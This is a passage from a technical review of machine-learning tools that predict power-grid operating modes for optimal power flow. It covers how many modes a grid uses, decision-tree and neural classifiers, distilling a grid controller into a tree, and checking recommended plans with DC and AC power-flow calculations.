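If the sampled situations match the real day, the guarantee allows the tool to lack a valid mode in at most 5% of the day's 288 five-minute intervals, which is about 14 intervals, or 72 minutes. On the 1,951-bus grid, the figure was 0.6%, or one or two intervals a day. These gaps would tend to cluster because demand and weather change gradually, so an unlisted mode that applies at 18:00 probably still applies at 18:05. The tool might work for weeks without a gap and then lack a valid mode for most of one evening.

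It therefore matters whether the grid is under stress on these evenings. Missing modes are rare by construction, and so are emergencies, but a rare situation isn't always dangerous. A quiet public holiday may be as unusual as a cold evening with a line out of service. There is some indirect evidence that missing modes and stress go together. When Ng and colleagues increased the variation on the 300-bus grid, new modes kept appearing and situations with no solution became more frequent. Neither they nor Misra and colleagues measured how close the grid was to its limits in the unlisted situations. Stressed situations are probably over-represented among them, but this evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much.

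Coverage also leaves out the worst cases. Both teams counted only situations in which some set of plant outputs meets demand within all limits. On the 162-bus grid, Ng and colleagues excluded 88 of 10,000 situations because no such set existed. In a control room, operators would have to switch lines or cut off customers in these situations, and a tool with 100% coverage by this definition might not help them.

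A builder can partly correct this by sampling more stressed situations. The list will then contain more of the modes that operators need help with. But the 95% guarantee will apply to the altered mix of situations, so the builder will need a separate estimate for an ordinary day.

### Weather, outages and changed layouts

When every load is sampled independently, total demand varies much less in relative terms than the individual loads do, because the highs and lows cancel out. Baù, Perbellini and Grillo (2025), in *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning*, point out that the relative variation of total demand shrinks with the square root of the number of loads. If 100 equal loads each vary independently by 3%, their total varies by only 0.3%. With 1,000 loads, it varies by about 0.1%.

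Real demand is correlated across districts, because a cold evening raises it in all of them at once. In the two-plant grid with an average demand of 95 MW, correlated districts fill the line in about 4% of situations. If the town instead consists of 100 equal districts that vary independently, 100 MW is more than 17 standard deviations above the average, and the line-full mode will practically never appear. This may partly explain why the French grids looked so simple.

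Baù and colleagues tested the effect on nine AC grids with 30 to 4,661 buses, using 10,000 situations for each. In one set they drew every load independently between zero and twice its usual value. In another they first drew a total demand and then distributed it among the loads. They then compared pairs of situations and measured the share of plants that had moved between minimum, intermediate and maximum output. On the 2,000-bus grid, this share averaged 5.6% with independent loads and 44.5% when they drew the total first. The difference shows that independent sampling can miss most of a large grid's variety, although the 44.5% does not describe normal operation because demand on a real grid varies far less in a day.

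In the same experiment, line limits, which supply labels such as "this corridor is full", changed much less. On the 2,000-bus grid, an average of 0.13% of lines differed between two situations even when the total varied, and the highest figure among the five largest grids was about 7%. An operator's list that named only the full lines might therefore stay short while the list of complete active sets grew. But Baù and colleagues' OPF covers only the intact grid, and the limits that N-1 security adds for the state after a fault could change this.

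Correlation can lengthen or shorten the list of modes. If one weather front drives most of the change, the grid passes through its modes in a predictable order and many combinations never arise. The list then has to cover more extreme high and low demand, but it may contain fewer unusual combinations. A builder would have to sample from realistic weather to find out which effect is stronger on a given grid.

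The builder could sample from the company's archive instead of simulating situations, but the guarantee assumes independent samples, and successive moments on a grid are nearly the same. A window of 13,259 consecutive five-minute intervals covers only 46 days. If the builder took that window from the summer, new modes could stop appearing before the first winter mode occurred.

Outages and switching cause a more basic problem because they change the flow equations. Misra, Ng, Deka and their colleagues all kept every line in service. The guarantee for the intact 1,951-bus model does not cover any of the 2,596 grids formed by removing one line. Many of those outages would hardly affect the list, but the builder has to check. A separate run for each would need at least 34 million OPF solutions. For the AC version, a single solution on Baù and colleagues' largest grid took 144 seconds on average,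 so one minimum-length run for one layout would take about 22 days without parallel computing. Substation switching creates far more layouts than single-line outages do. In Viebahn and colleagues' Dutch example, three substations allow about 600,000.

A tool can also work without a list of modes. *Learning an Optimally Reduced Formulation of OPF through Meta-optimization* (2019) varied line capacities, line reactances and plant limits as well as demand, and trained a neural network to predict separately whether each limit would be reached. Such a tool can produce a combination of limits that nobody has seen before. However, it has no fixed set of modes for operators to learn, and giving them such a set was the reason for showing them modes.

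### Whether the number stays small under the full equations

The AC version of OPF adds voltage and reactive power limits, so each active set has more to cover. One situation may also have more than one mode. According to *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), the AC problem can have several local optima. These are solutions cheaper than any nearby alternative but not necessarily the cheapest overall. Two solvers, or one solver with two starting points, could therefore report different active sets for the same demand.

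In *OPF-Learn*, Joswig-Jones, Baker and Zamzam (2021) counted active sets on five AC grids with up to 118 buses. They sampled 10,000 situations in which each load varied independently by up to 20%, and another 10,000 spread over nearly all the demands the grid could serve. On the 30-bus grid they found 7 active sets in the first sample and 9,931 in the second, so almost every situation in the second sample had its own mode. On the 118-bus grid the counts were 2,731 and 9,980, and both were still rising when sampling ended.

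The wide sample includes demands that no operator will ever see, such as an enormous load at one bus, so its counts don't predict how many modes a real control room would encounter. The narrow sample is harder to dismiss. Misra and colleagues had found two modes on a 118-bus grid with the DC equations and a variation of 3%. Joswig-Jones and colleagues changed both the equations and the spread of demand, so it is unclear which change accounts for the increase to 2,731.

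Researchers have more recently treated the exact list as impractical. In *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies*, Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict AC solutions directly on grids with 89, 300 and 1,354 buses. They wanted to sort their training situations by active set, but decided against it because the number of combinations grows exponentially and many never occur. Instead, they trained a second network to predict which limits each situation would reach. They used its predictions to choose more training situations similar to the worst failures.

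They did this because they had noticed that many of the largest errors came from situations whose active sets were scarce in the training data. In their example, a cheap plant can supply 40 units at 10 each, and a second plant charges 30 per unit. Trained mostly on demands below 40, the network predicted costs there almost perfectly. At a demand of 40.51, the true cost is 10 × 40 + 30 × 0.51 = 415.3, but the network predicted 403.5, about what the total would be if the cheap plant could supply everything. (Li and colleagues' text swaps the predicted and true costs, as the prices show.) Adding examples from the second mode cut the error by 43%. On the real benchmarks, choosing training situations by active set also reduced the largest errors more than the other sampling methods they tried.

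Neither Li and colleagues nor Baù and colleagues report how many distinct modes their grids used, so these two studies do not show whether the number stays small on a large AC grid. Neither group tested a grid dominated by wind and solar power. Wind output can change by far more than 3% within an hour, and on the 300-bus grid the list of modes kept growing when demand varied by only 4%. The evidence for a short list comes from DC models with every line in service and small, independent changes in demand. For a grid with a lot of wind, planned outages and regular switching, it is safer to assume that there are thousands of exact active sets.

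A tool for operators could still have a short list if its builder merged similar active sets. Baù and colleagues object to counting distinct patterns because a count ignores how much the patterns differ, and two patterns that differ in one small plant are the same for most purposes. Deka and Misra suggest looking for groups of limits that become active together. However, an exact active set supplies enough equations to calculate every plant's output, while a merged mode such as "the northern corridor is full" leaves some outputs undetermined, so the tool needs a further calculation to find them. The builder also has to decide which differences an operator can safely ignore, and DiscoverMass does not help with that decision.

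## Predicting the mode from the current state of the grid

The tool has to choose a mode from the builder's list to suit the current situation. Misra and colleagues' method tries every listed mode. It needs no learning, but it slows down as the list grows and doesn't show an operator which features of the situation led to the choice. A tool can instead learn a map from the state of the grid (demand, wind and sometimes switch positions) to the mode. The learning method determines what an operator can read besides the mode's name.

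Some learned tools predict plant outputs directly, without first predicting a mode. The baseline networks in *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for learned OPF, do this, and in the AC version they also predict the voltages at the generators. An operator using them would see a list of numbers instead of a mode.

### Ranked modes from a neural classifier

Deka and Misra trained a neural network that takes the deviation in demand at each bus and outputs a probability for each listed mode. They used 40,000 situations for training and 10,000 for testing, on the four of their nine benchmark grids that had more than three modes. The table shows how often their deepest network ranked the right mode first, in its top two, or in its top three.

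| Grid | Modes | First choice right | In first two | In first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-bus | 7 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 73-bus | 24 | 63.6% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| 162-bus | 17 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 300-bus | 78 | 93.7% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In use, the tool would compute a plan for each of the top three modes and keep the cheapest workable one. An operator could also see the ranking, for example "northern corridor full, 60%; both corridors full, 35%", and learn that the choice was close. But Deka and Misra did not check whether modes given a 60% probability are right 60% of the time, and the ranking doesn't show which district's demand or which wind farm put one mode ahead of another.

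These accuracies apply only to modes on the list. If a list covers 95% of situations and the network picks the right mode in 94% of those, the tool is right in 0.95 × 0.94, or about 89%, of all situations.

A two-layer network did about as well as a five-layer one. Deka and Misra explain that flat boundaries separate the modes in the DC version of OPF, and they concede that a neural network may be "an unnecessary sophistication" there. They chose one with the AC version and yes-or-no decisions in mind. A simpler method that is easier to interpret might therefore have matched it on these grids, but they did not try one.

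Other networks predict the limits one by one. The network in *Constraints and Variables Reduction for Optimal Power Flow* (2024) first predicts which lines are congested, then uses the result to predict which plants run at maximum, much as an operator might describe the grid. Its training accuracy reached about 96%, but a mistake about a line can lead to mistakes about the plants.

Such percentages need a baseline, because most limits are inactive, meaning they aren't reached, most of the time. In *Warm-starting active-set solvers using graph neural networks* (2025), a neural network correctly classified 95.4% of limits as active or inactive in synthetic optimisation problems with 40 limits each. Marking every limit as inactive would have scored 83.0%. The network still missed about one in ten of the active limits, which define the mode.

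### How a decision tree chooses

A decision tree applies a series of tests, each comparing an input with a threshold, until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, that holds a single answer. The two-plant grid needs only one test, which checks whether demand is above 100 MW.

The tree grows quickly when a boundary depends on several inputs at once. Suppose the town has two districts, each equally likely to draw anything from 0 to 100 MW. The line is full when the districts together draw more than 100 MW, and plant B can cover any shortfall. A tree that tests one district at a time can only approximate this slanted boundary with steps. If it tests only whether the first district draws more than 50 MW, it gives the wrong mode in 25% of situations. Three well-placed tests on two levels reduce this to 12.5%, and seven tests on three levels reduce it to 6.25%. Each further level halves the error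 and doubles the size of the tree.

If the builder adds total demand to the inputs, one test is enough to classify every situation correctly. The builder can also allow slanted tests, which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. An operator can easily read "first district plus second district above 100 MW", but a weighted sum of 90 loads is hardly more readable than a neural network.

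In *The Voice of Optimization*, Bertsimas and Stellato (2018) objected that Misra and colleagues' method gives no insight into how the inputs affect the choice. They compared ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and neural networks. Each model predicted a "strategy", meaning the active set plus the values of any yes-or-no decisions. It could propose three strategies, and the software kept the best. The test problems included shipping goods and controlling a hybrid car, but none involved a power grid.

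On problems with 20 or fewer strategies, the ordinary trees and the networks generally differed by at most one solved case in 100. The gap widened on some problems with more strategies. In a car-control problem with 35 strategies, the network solved all 100 test cases, the ordinary tree 93 and the slanted tree 89. Bertsimas and Stellato conclude that ordinary trees become less accurate because of the number of strategies rather than the size of the problem. Each problem had only 100 test cases, so each of these gaps reflects a small number of errors.

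A decision tree can have readable tests even when the strategies at its leaves are unreadable. Bertsimas and Stellato printed a tree for choosing where to open facilities, a problem with 1,860 variables and 2,010 constraints. They rightly call the tree simple, but they had no space to print the three strategies at its leaves.

### Which plants run on a windy grid

*Explaining the solutions of the unit commitment with interpretable machine learning* (Lumbreras, Tejada and Elechiguerra, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to build such a tree for a power grid. Unit commitment is the calculation of which plants to run in each hour of the coming day, so the modes here are patterns of running plants. Lumbreras and colleagues wanted to extract automatically what operators learn from experience about "which plants are needed under which conditions".

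They used a model grid with 118 buses, 186 lines and 54 thermal plants. They calculated the cheapest 24-hour schedule for each of 365 wind scenarios based on weather data for Spanish regions, which gave 8,760 hourly patterns. In the main case, ten wind farms produced 1,713 MW on average, or 43% of average demand. These scenarios vary far more than those in the studies that counted active sets. But demand followed the same daily profile in every scenario and all lines stayed in service, so the tree covers windy and calm days but no cold evenings or outages.

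They built the tree in four steps:

1. For each hour, they calculated net demand (demand minus wind) for the whole grid and at each of the ten buses with a wind farm. They added the difference between that hour's net demand and the value in each of the three hours before and after. This gave 11 × 7 = 77 inputs. The later hours would have to come from a forecast.
2. They ranked the inputs with a random forest, a large set of trees that vote, and kept the best 15. (They mention that people can handle only about nine variables at once, but do not explain why they then kept 15.)
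3. They trained one tree to predict the on/off state of all 54 plants together, with at most six tests in a row. It had 56 leaves. A separate tree for each plant would have needed about two levels fewer, but there would have been 54 trees to read.
4. They merged leaves with the same or nearly the same pattern. Twelve leaves duplicated others exactly, and merging a few more left 39 distinct patterns. They also grouped plants that switch on and off together, which reduced 54 plants to 19 groups.

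The tree's lookup table therefore shrinks from 56 × 54 = 3,024 entries to 39 × 19 = 741. One group consists of 26 plants that almost never ran, and another of three plants that the tree always switches on, so an operator only has to learn about the remaining 25 plants.

Lumbreras and colleagues trained the tree on 80% of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. They compared it with gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many trees and is too complex to read, and with a baseline that always predicts each plant's usual state. Accuracy is averaged over plants, so multiplying the error rate by the number of plants gives the average number predicted wrongly per hour.

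| Method | Accuracy | Plants wrong per hour, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the usual state | 91.02% | 4.85 |
| Merged tree, 39 patterns | 96.73% | 1.77 |
| Gradient boosting | 97.68% | 1.25 |

The readable tree gets about half a plant more wrong per hour than gradient boosting, and achieves 86% of gradient boosting's improvement over guessing. Merging the leaves and plants barely lowered the tree's score, which was 96.77% before the merging. All three methods' scores are raised by the 29 plants that are nearly always on or nearly always off, which are easy to predict. If almost all the errors fall on the other 25 plants, the tree is right about those 93% of the time, gradient boosting 95% and guessing 81%.

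The percentages are also not comparable with Deka and Misra's, who counted a prediction as right only if the entire active set was right. Lumbreras and colleagues scored each plant separately and did not report how often the tree predicted the whole pattern correctly. If errors at the 54 plants were independent, the whole pattern would be right in only 0.9673^54, or about 17%, of hours. The true share is likely to be higher because errors probably cluster in difficult hours, but it can't be calculated from the average of 1.77 wrong plants. An operator would also care about the type of error, because running an unnecessary plant wastes money, while a missing plant can leave the grid short of power.

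They also predicted whether the plants' minimum-output limits were active, which is closer to predicting an active set. On this task the baseline scored only 63.8%, the merged tree 92.1% and gradient boosting 94.7%. The tree did much better than the baseline, but it trailed gradient boosting, which is unreadable, by more than it did when predicting which plants were running.

The first tests in the tree mostly concern total net demand, and conditions at particular buses appear only near the bottom. An experienced operator already knows that more plants run when net demand is high. They might learn something new from the tests near the bottom, such as that a wind farm's output affects which local plant has to run, but those tests are the hardest to reach.

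Some tests in a decision tree are easy to read but don't correspond to anything on the grid. In a companion tree that predicts plant outputs, several branches depend on whether the hour comes after the first, second or third of the day. Lumbreras and colleagues explain that the hour was never an input. These branches reflect missing values, which occur because the first hours of the day have no earlier hours to compare with.

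### Line flows and rare hours

The companion trees predict amounts by fitting a straight line at each leaf, so that, for example, a plant's predicted output rises by a fixed amount for each extra megawatt of net demand. Their typical error for plant outputs was 63% lower than that of always guessing the average. For line flows it was only 42% lower, a smaller reduction than that of gradient boosting (60%) or even an ordinary linear formula (49%).

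Lumbreras and colleagues attribute this to the tree using a single input at each leaf. A plant's output depends mostly on total net demand, but the flow on a line depends on what every substation feeds in or draws out. The linear formula uses all 15 inputs, but it isn't readable either, because 186 lines require nearly 3,000 numbers. The tree is therefore weakest on line flows, which misled the operators at Landesbergen in 2006. It might correctly show which plants should run but poorly predict which line they will overload.

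The researchers also warn that their method learns common situations first and may ignore rare or extreme ones, because leaving them out adds little to the average error. Under their settings, each leaf must contain at least 12 of the roughly 7,000 training hours, so a pattern that occurs in 11 hours cannot have its own leaf, however serious those hours are. The tree then assigns those hours to a leaf with a more common pattern, and the operator sees a short, plausible explanation for the wrong mode.

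Lumbreras and colleagues argue against repeating the rare hours in the training data until they are as frequent as the others. The tree would learn relationships from very few examples and perform worse on ordinary days, and a test with the same artificial mix would not show the decline. They recommend generating a separate set of scenarios for the behaviour one wants to explain.

According to their abstract, someone unfamiliar with the grid could understand the result. This is their own judgement, since they did not show the tree to an operator or anyone else. They do not propose replacing the calculation with the tree, and they consider even gradient boosting too inaccurate for that.

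### Earlier trees for grid security

Engineers had long used decision trees to predict whether a grid would survive a fault. *From Optimization-Based Machine Learning to Interpretable Security Rules for Operation* explored the trade-off between accuracy and readability in tree-based security rules, measuring readability by tree depth. On a 68-bus grid, its training methods produced better trees than the standard method, even with far fewer examples.

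In *Sample-Derived Disjunctive Rules for Secure Power System Operation*, Cremer, Konstantelos and colleagues (2018) found that a decision tree can do well on ordinary accuracy tests yet be unreliable when an optimiser uses it to choose plant outputs. They trained a tree with 200 leaves on 500,000 random situations on a 39-bus grid to predict whether the grid could survive the loss of any one line without cutting off customers. Its test error was at most 0.02%. But when they used an optimiser to find the cheapest plant outputs that the tree classed as safe, at least 70% of the resulting plans were unsafe.

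This happens because the cheapest plan usually lies right at the edge of what the rules allow, which is where the tree makes its few errors. Random test situations seldom fall there. Cremer and colleagues fixed this by moving every threshold 48 MW towards the safe side, after which all 100 test cases were safe at about 1% extra cost. The cost might be higher elsewhere, because the plants in their example had similar prices. A mode classifier faces a related risk, because modes change where a limit starts to bind, and a TSO that runs its grid as cheaply as possible may spend much of its time near such points.

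### A tree that imitates a neural controller

Lumbreras and colleagues could train their tree on optimal schedules because a solver can compute them. There are too many possible sequences of switching decisions over several weeks to search, so researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error in a simulator. Distillation then trains a simple, readable model, the student, to imitate the network, the teacher. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a well-known method for extracting trees from networks. *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* applied tree extraction to emergency load shedding, using a tree whose tests can combine several variables.

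*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) predicts topological actions from the current state of the grid. The simulated grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. At each five-minute step, the controller chooses one of 219 actions, most of which change a substation's layout, so it is choosing the next operating mode.

They trained the teacher for 200,000 steps, rewarding it for keeping the grid running and leaving spare capacity on the lines. They then recorded situations in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each situation, they sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities, so the same situation could appear with different actions. They trained a decision tree with at most 100 leaves on these records and, for comparison, a random forest of 100 trees.

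The tree has 100 leaves and up to 18 tests in a row. The forest has 190,628 nodes, too many for a person to read. The tree's action matched the teacher's first choice in 78.3% of test situations and was among the teacher's top three in 99.9%. The forest matched the first choice in 63.3%, probably because it averaged over the contradictory answers.

Dmitruka and Freivalds next let each controller run the grid in 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

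| Controller | Survived one week | Survived two weeks | Survived three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Neural network (teacher) | 72 | 53 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 85 | 72 | 59 |
| Random forest | 85 | 72 | 59 |

The students outperformed their teacher. The researchers attribute this to the teacher's incomplete training, which meant it sometimes chose a worse action by chance when several had similar probabilities, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in the same situation. If they are right, having the teacher always take its most probable action might close part of the gap, but they do not report that comparison.

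The teacher also relied heavily on two actions, one at substation 8 and one at substation 3. In the drawing of the tree's top three levels, a single node with the substation 8 action covers 89.6% of the samples, though it may split further at lower levels. The tree and the forest matched the teacher's actions at quite different rates but survived for almost exactly the same total time, which suggests that a few actions accounted for most of their performance. Testing a controller limited to those two actions would have shown how much the other leaves contribute.

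In one of the episodes it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, which the simulator tolerates for a short time, so completing an episode does not mean the grid stayed within its limits throughout. In 41 of the 100 episodes, the grid failed before the three weeks were over. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe the tree as a candidate for decision support that would need separate safety checks, and they did not test it with operators.

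### Why the tree does not explain the network

To find out which inputs each controller used, Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured the effect on its decisions. For the teacher, the most important input was the loading of one particular line, and line loadings mattered most overall. For the tree and the forest, the most important input was the busbar to which a particular element was connected, and such connections mattered most overall. This method can mislead when inputs vary together, as they do on a grid, but the tree's own structure also suggests that connections matter more than line loadings. Of its 20 most important inputs, 14 are connections and only two are line loadings.

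The way they selected the training data may have contributed to this. Suppose a network couples two busbars whenever a line exceeds 90% of its limit. If the training data include only situations in which that line is heavily loaded, the records differ little in loading but do differ in whether the busbars are already coupled. A tree trained on these records may learn "if the busbars are separate, couple them". It would agree with the network on nearly every record, but it would also advise coupling the busbars with the line at 40% of its limit, when the network would do nothing.

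The path through a tree completely and correctly explains the tree's own recommendation, because the software produces that recommendation by following the tests along the path. It doesn't explain the network's choice, which differs from the tree's in about one situation in five. Even when the two agree, the tree may have tested a busbar connection while the network responded to a line loading. A change in that loading could then alter the network's choice without altering the path that the operator reads.

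*MoËT* (2019) distinguishes reward, which is how well the student performs, from fidelity, which is how often it takes the same action as its teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree has a higher reward than its teacher and moderate fidelity. This kind of fidelity compares only actions, so a student could match its teacher in every tested situation and still use different inputs from its teacher.

If the tree makes the recommendation, a TSO's operator can read the actual rule behind it, and the network no longer matters. If the network makes the recommendation and the tree is only shown as an explanation, the operator may check a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The tree performed better here, so there was no reason to keep using the network, but the choice is harder when the network performs better.

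### When a tree stops being readable

None of these researchers measured how large a tree people can read. They used limits on its depth or number of leaves as a substitute for readability, but the right limit depends on what someone needs to read. An operator who wants the reason for one recommendation follows a single path, which has at most 6 tests in Lumbreras and colleagues' tree and at most 18 in Dmitruka and Freivalds'. An engineer who has to approve the tool needs to examine every leaf, and a table with 741 entries is long even if each entry is only "on" or "off".

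The number of modes sets a minimum depth. A tree with D levels of tests has at most 2^D leaves, and each mode needs at least one leaf, so for K modes:

D ≥ log₂ K

A binary tree needs at least 4 levels to distinguish ten modes, 7 for the 78 modes that Deka and Misra found on the 300-bus grid, and 12 for the 2,993 that Misra and colleagues found on the 240-bus grid. Actual trees need more levels because several leaves often lead to the same mode. Fixing the depth at six limits the tool to at most 64 modes, even if the grid uses more.

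Depth is also an unreliable measure of how easy a tree is to read. In *MoËT*, a formula chooses between several small trees. The best version outperformed a six-level VIPER tree using two trees with no tests, each of which always gives the same action, so the formula alone determined which action was taken. Slanted tests also make a tree shallower but each step harder to read.

A builder can sometimes make a tree smaller without losing accuracy, as Lumbreras and colleagues did by merging leaves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that trees distilled with VIPER do not achieve the best balance of size and performance, so a tree optimised directly for the task may be smaller and perform better. Inputs that match the physics, such as total net demand, also help.

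On average, the readable trees in these studies lost little accuracy: half a plant per hour for Lumbreras and colleagues, up to seven cases in 100 for Bertsimas and Stellato's ordinary trees, and none for Dmitruka and Freivalds. But these averages come mostly from common situations or very small grids. Cutting a tree down to keep it readable removes the leaves that matter least to the average, which are the ones for rare situations. The loss would be easier to judge if researchers also reported accuracy separately for the hours in which a line was close to its limit.

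## Checking a recommended mode before anyone acts on it

A classifier or decision tree sometimes recommends the wrong mode. In DC optimal power flow (OPF), the tool can detect this error before an operator sees the recommendation. Errors in the grid model or the measurements are harder to detect because the check usually uses the same model and measurements.

### The test for a candidate mode

In the test from Misra and colleagues, the tool solves a reduced problem that keeps only the balance of supply and demand and the limits in the candidate's active set. It then checks the resulting plan against all the other limits. If the plan breaks any of them, the tool discards the candidate. Otherwise, the plan is the cheapest one for the full problem.

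Ignoring limits can only add plans to choose from, so the lowest cost in the reduced problem can't be higher than the lowest cost in the full problem. If the lowest-cost plan in the reduced problem also respects the ignored limits, the full problem allows it too, so its cost can't be lower either, and the two costs must be equal. The argument doesn't depend on how the tool picked the candidate, so a plan that passes this check is optimal even if the tool guessed the mode at random.

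In the two-plant grid, plant A sends up to 100 MW to the town over the line, and plant B in the town produces up to 60 MW. The test gives these results:

| Demand | "A carries the town" | "The line is full, so B covers the rest" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | A 80, B 0: passes | A 100, B −20: fails, B is below zero |
| 130 MW | A 130, B 0: fails, 130 MW on a 100 MW line | A 100, B 30: passes |
| 170 MW | A 170, B 0: fails, 170 MW on a 100 MW line | A 100, B 70: fails, B can produce only 60 |

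Ng and colleagues use a faster version, which assumes that the plan reaches every limit in the active set exactly. One matrix multiplication then gives the outputs, but a plan that passes can be too expensive. Suppose the builder compiled the list when B was the cheaper plant, so it includes the mode "B at maximum". At 130 MW this mode gives 60 MW from B and 70 MW from A, which breaks no limit but costs 4,400 euros an hour at current prices instead of 3,500. Keeping the cheapest plan that passes, as Ng and colleagues do, helps only if the list also contains a better mode. Solving the reduced problem would have revealed that the mode was outdated, because with only B's maximum to respect, lowering B and raising A always saves money, so there is no cheapest plan.

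The proof requires the true minimum of the reduced problem. Solvers find it in the DC version, but in the AC version they usually find a local optimum, so a plan that passes the check is workable but may not be the cheapest. In the AC version, even the correct mode can fail the check, because the reduced problem leaves out limits that aren't binding at the best solution, and one of those limits may be what rules out a cheaper solution elsewhere.

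### What to tell the operator when every candidate fails

At 170 MW both modes fail because no plan can meet the demand. The line can bring in 100 MW and B can add 60 MW, which leaves the town 10 MW short. On a real grid, the same result could also mean that the right mode is missing from the list, which the coverage guarantee allows in up to 5% of situations. If the tool tested only a classifier's top three modes, the right one may be ranked lower.

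Deka and Misra's classifier gives no warning when a situation is unlike any in its training data. Its final step makes the probabilities of the listed modes add up to one, so it has no output for "none of these" and can assign a high probability to a familiar mode even in such a situation.

The tool should therefore test the remaining modes and then solve the full OPF. If it finds a solution, it can show the plan and the limits reached, and indicate that this pattern is not on its list. If there is no solution, the operator needs to know how much demand cannot be met. Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility*, use a common method to find this amount. They let the calculation cut demand at a price far above any plant's, so it does so only when nothing else works.

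For the two-plant grid, the message could read: "No workable plan at 170 MW. The line is full, B is at its maximum and 10 MW is missing." The operator can then look for a remedy outside the calculation, such as a battery, a switching action or a limited cut in consumption. Showing the nearest mode under its usual name, "B covers the rest", would be dangerous because B can't supply the missing 10 MW.

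### From the DC plan to AC power flow

A plan that passes the test is optimal only for the equations the tool used. Baker's *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) argues mathematically that no DC solution satisfies the AC equations, even after an adjustment for losses. The gap grows as the grid becomes more heavily loaded, which is when operators most need the DC test to be accurate.

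Suppose the line in the two-plant grid loses 3% of its power at full load, so only 97 of the 100 MW sent reach the town. At a demand of 159 MW, the DC test accepts the line-full mode with B at 59 MW. But B would have to produce 62 MW, more than it can. An AC power flow, which calculates the flows and voltages a plan would produce, reveals the shortfall.

Johnson and Shin estimated how much of a DC plan has to change before it works on the AC grid. On each benchmark grid, they looked for the smallest group of plants whose outputs had to change, then calculated the cheapest plan with those plants free to adjust. On average, the group made up 15.6% of generating capacity, and the repaired plan cost 1.10% more than the AC optimum. On a French grid with 6,515 buses, 152 plants had to be free to adjust, and the cost rose by 1.95%. Real repairs probably cost more, because the calculation also optimized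 all voltages and reactive power.

A repair of this size can move a plant off the limit the mode is named after, so the tool should recompute the label from the repaired plan. Johnson and Shin did not look at active sets, so it is unknown how often the label would change.

Modes that include switching or on/off decisions are harder to repair, because the plant outputs can change but the layout is fixed. In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, Crozier (2025) studied 13 networks on which the decisions chosen with the DC equations had no AC solution. A software search for other decisions with a similar DC cost found a workable alternative in all 13 cases. This shows the value of sending several candidates to the AC check instead of one, but not how common the problem is, since Crozier chose these networks because they fail.

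### How approximation errors affect the choice of layout

The most recent evidence on these errors comes from *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* (Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues, 2026), which compares four ways of scoring substation layouts while software searches for a better one. Two methods keep plant outputs at the market's schedule and add up the line overloads, one using DC power flow and the other AC. The other two find the cheapest workable outputs for each layout, again using DC or AC equations. The researchers then judged the layouts by their redispatch cost under AC optimal power flow (OPF).

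They ran each score on a 118-bus grid at 50 congested operating points, four times each with different random choices. When a score held plant outputs fixed, its best layout often made redispatch more expensive than leaving the grid alone. More accurate equations did not solve this. The search that used AC power flow kept more layouts with no AC OPF solution than either DC search did. In 199 of its 200 runs, it ranked the original layout first because it found none with less overload. Both scores that adjusted the outputs led to cheaper layouts. On a 793-bus grid, none of the layouts kept by the fixed-output searches improved on the original.

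A layout can therefore pass one AC check and fail another. If the power flow calculation has a solution, the flows are physically possible, but redispatching the plants may not bring them within limits. Allowing for redispatch mattered more in this study than switching from DC to AC equations. But some layouts that passed on their DC scores had no AC solution, so a tool that searches with DC equations needs an AC check at the end.

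Bannmüller and colleagues also tried to predict which score would work best from how well each one ranked a fixed collection of layouts, taken from the search that used AC OPF. The prediction failed. How well each score ranked the layouts visited in its own search did match the results, but those layouts are known only after the search. At a typical operating point, the fixed collection and the visited layouts had only 11–14% in common. Similarly, Cremer and colleagues' decision tree did well on random tests but poorly on the plans an optimiser chose. A builder should therefore check an approximation on the layouts the tool actually recommends. Bannmüller and colleagues studied only two benchmark grids with every element in service, so their results don't show how the scores would perform under N-1 security.

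### Faults, voltage and stability

The next check, for N-1 security, removes each element in turn and recalculates the flows. *EPIGRIDS* (2026), which documents seven synthetic US grids, counts 132,788 single outages for its eastern grid. The check can miss an overload on a line that the software isn't set to monitor. Four of the released *EPIGRIDS* files leave every 69 kV line unmonitored by default, and the researchers had to include those lines for their own analysis. The check also depends on the limits entered for each line, which have to account for a neighbouring operator's relay settings, such as RWE's in 2006.

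AC power flow also gives the voltage at every bus, which the tool can compare with the permitted range. This check fails if the range is too wide, as it was in Spain in 2025, or if plants do not respond to voltage as the model assumes. If the calculation has chosen new voltage settings for the generators, the plan is safe only if someone orders those settings too, so the tool has to show them with the mode.

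None of these calculations covers the seconds after a fault or a switching action, when generators may swing against each other. That takes a time-domain simulation, which follows the grid in small time steps. Because this is slow, *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) uses it last, to find the best of the candidates after a simplified model has produced a shortlist and an AC calculation has repaired them. The simulation tests only the disturbances someone chose to simulate, and it needs a correct model of how each machine behaves.

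Developers may leave some checks out of a tool. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a tool on trial at two European transmission system operators. It checks power flows using AC equations, including flows after outages, but leaves short-circuit and stability studies to the operators because running every check would take too much computing. A label such as "verified" would hide these omissions, so a tool should list the checks it ran and those it skipped.

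### Whether the grid can reach the new mode

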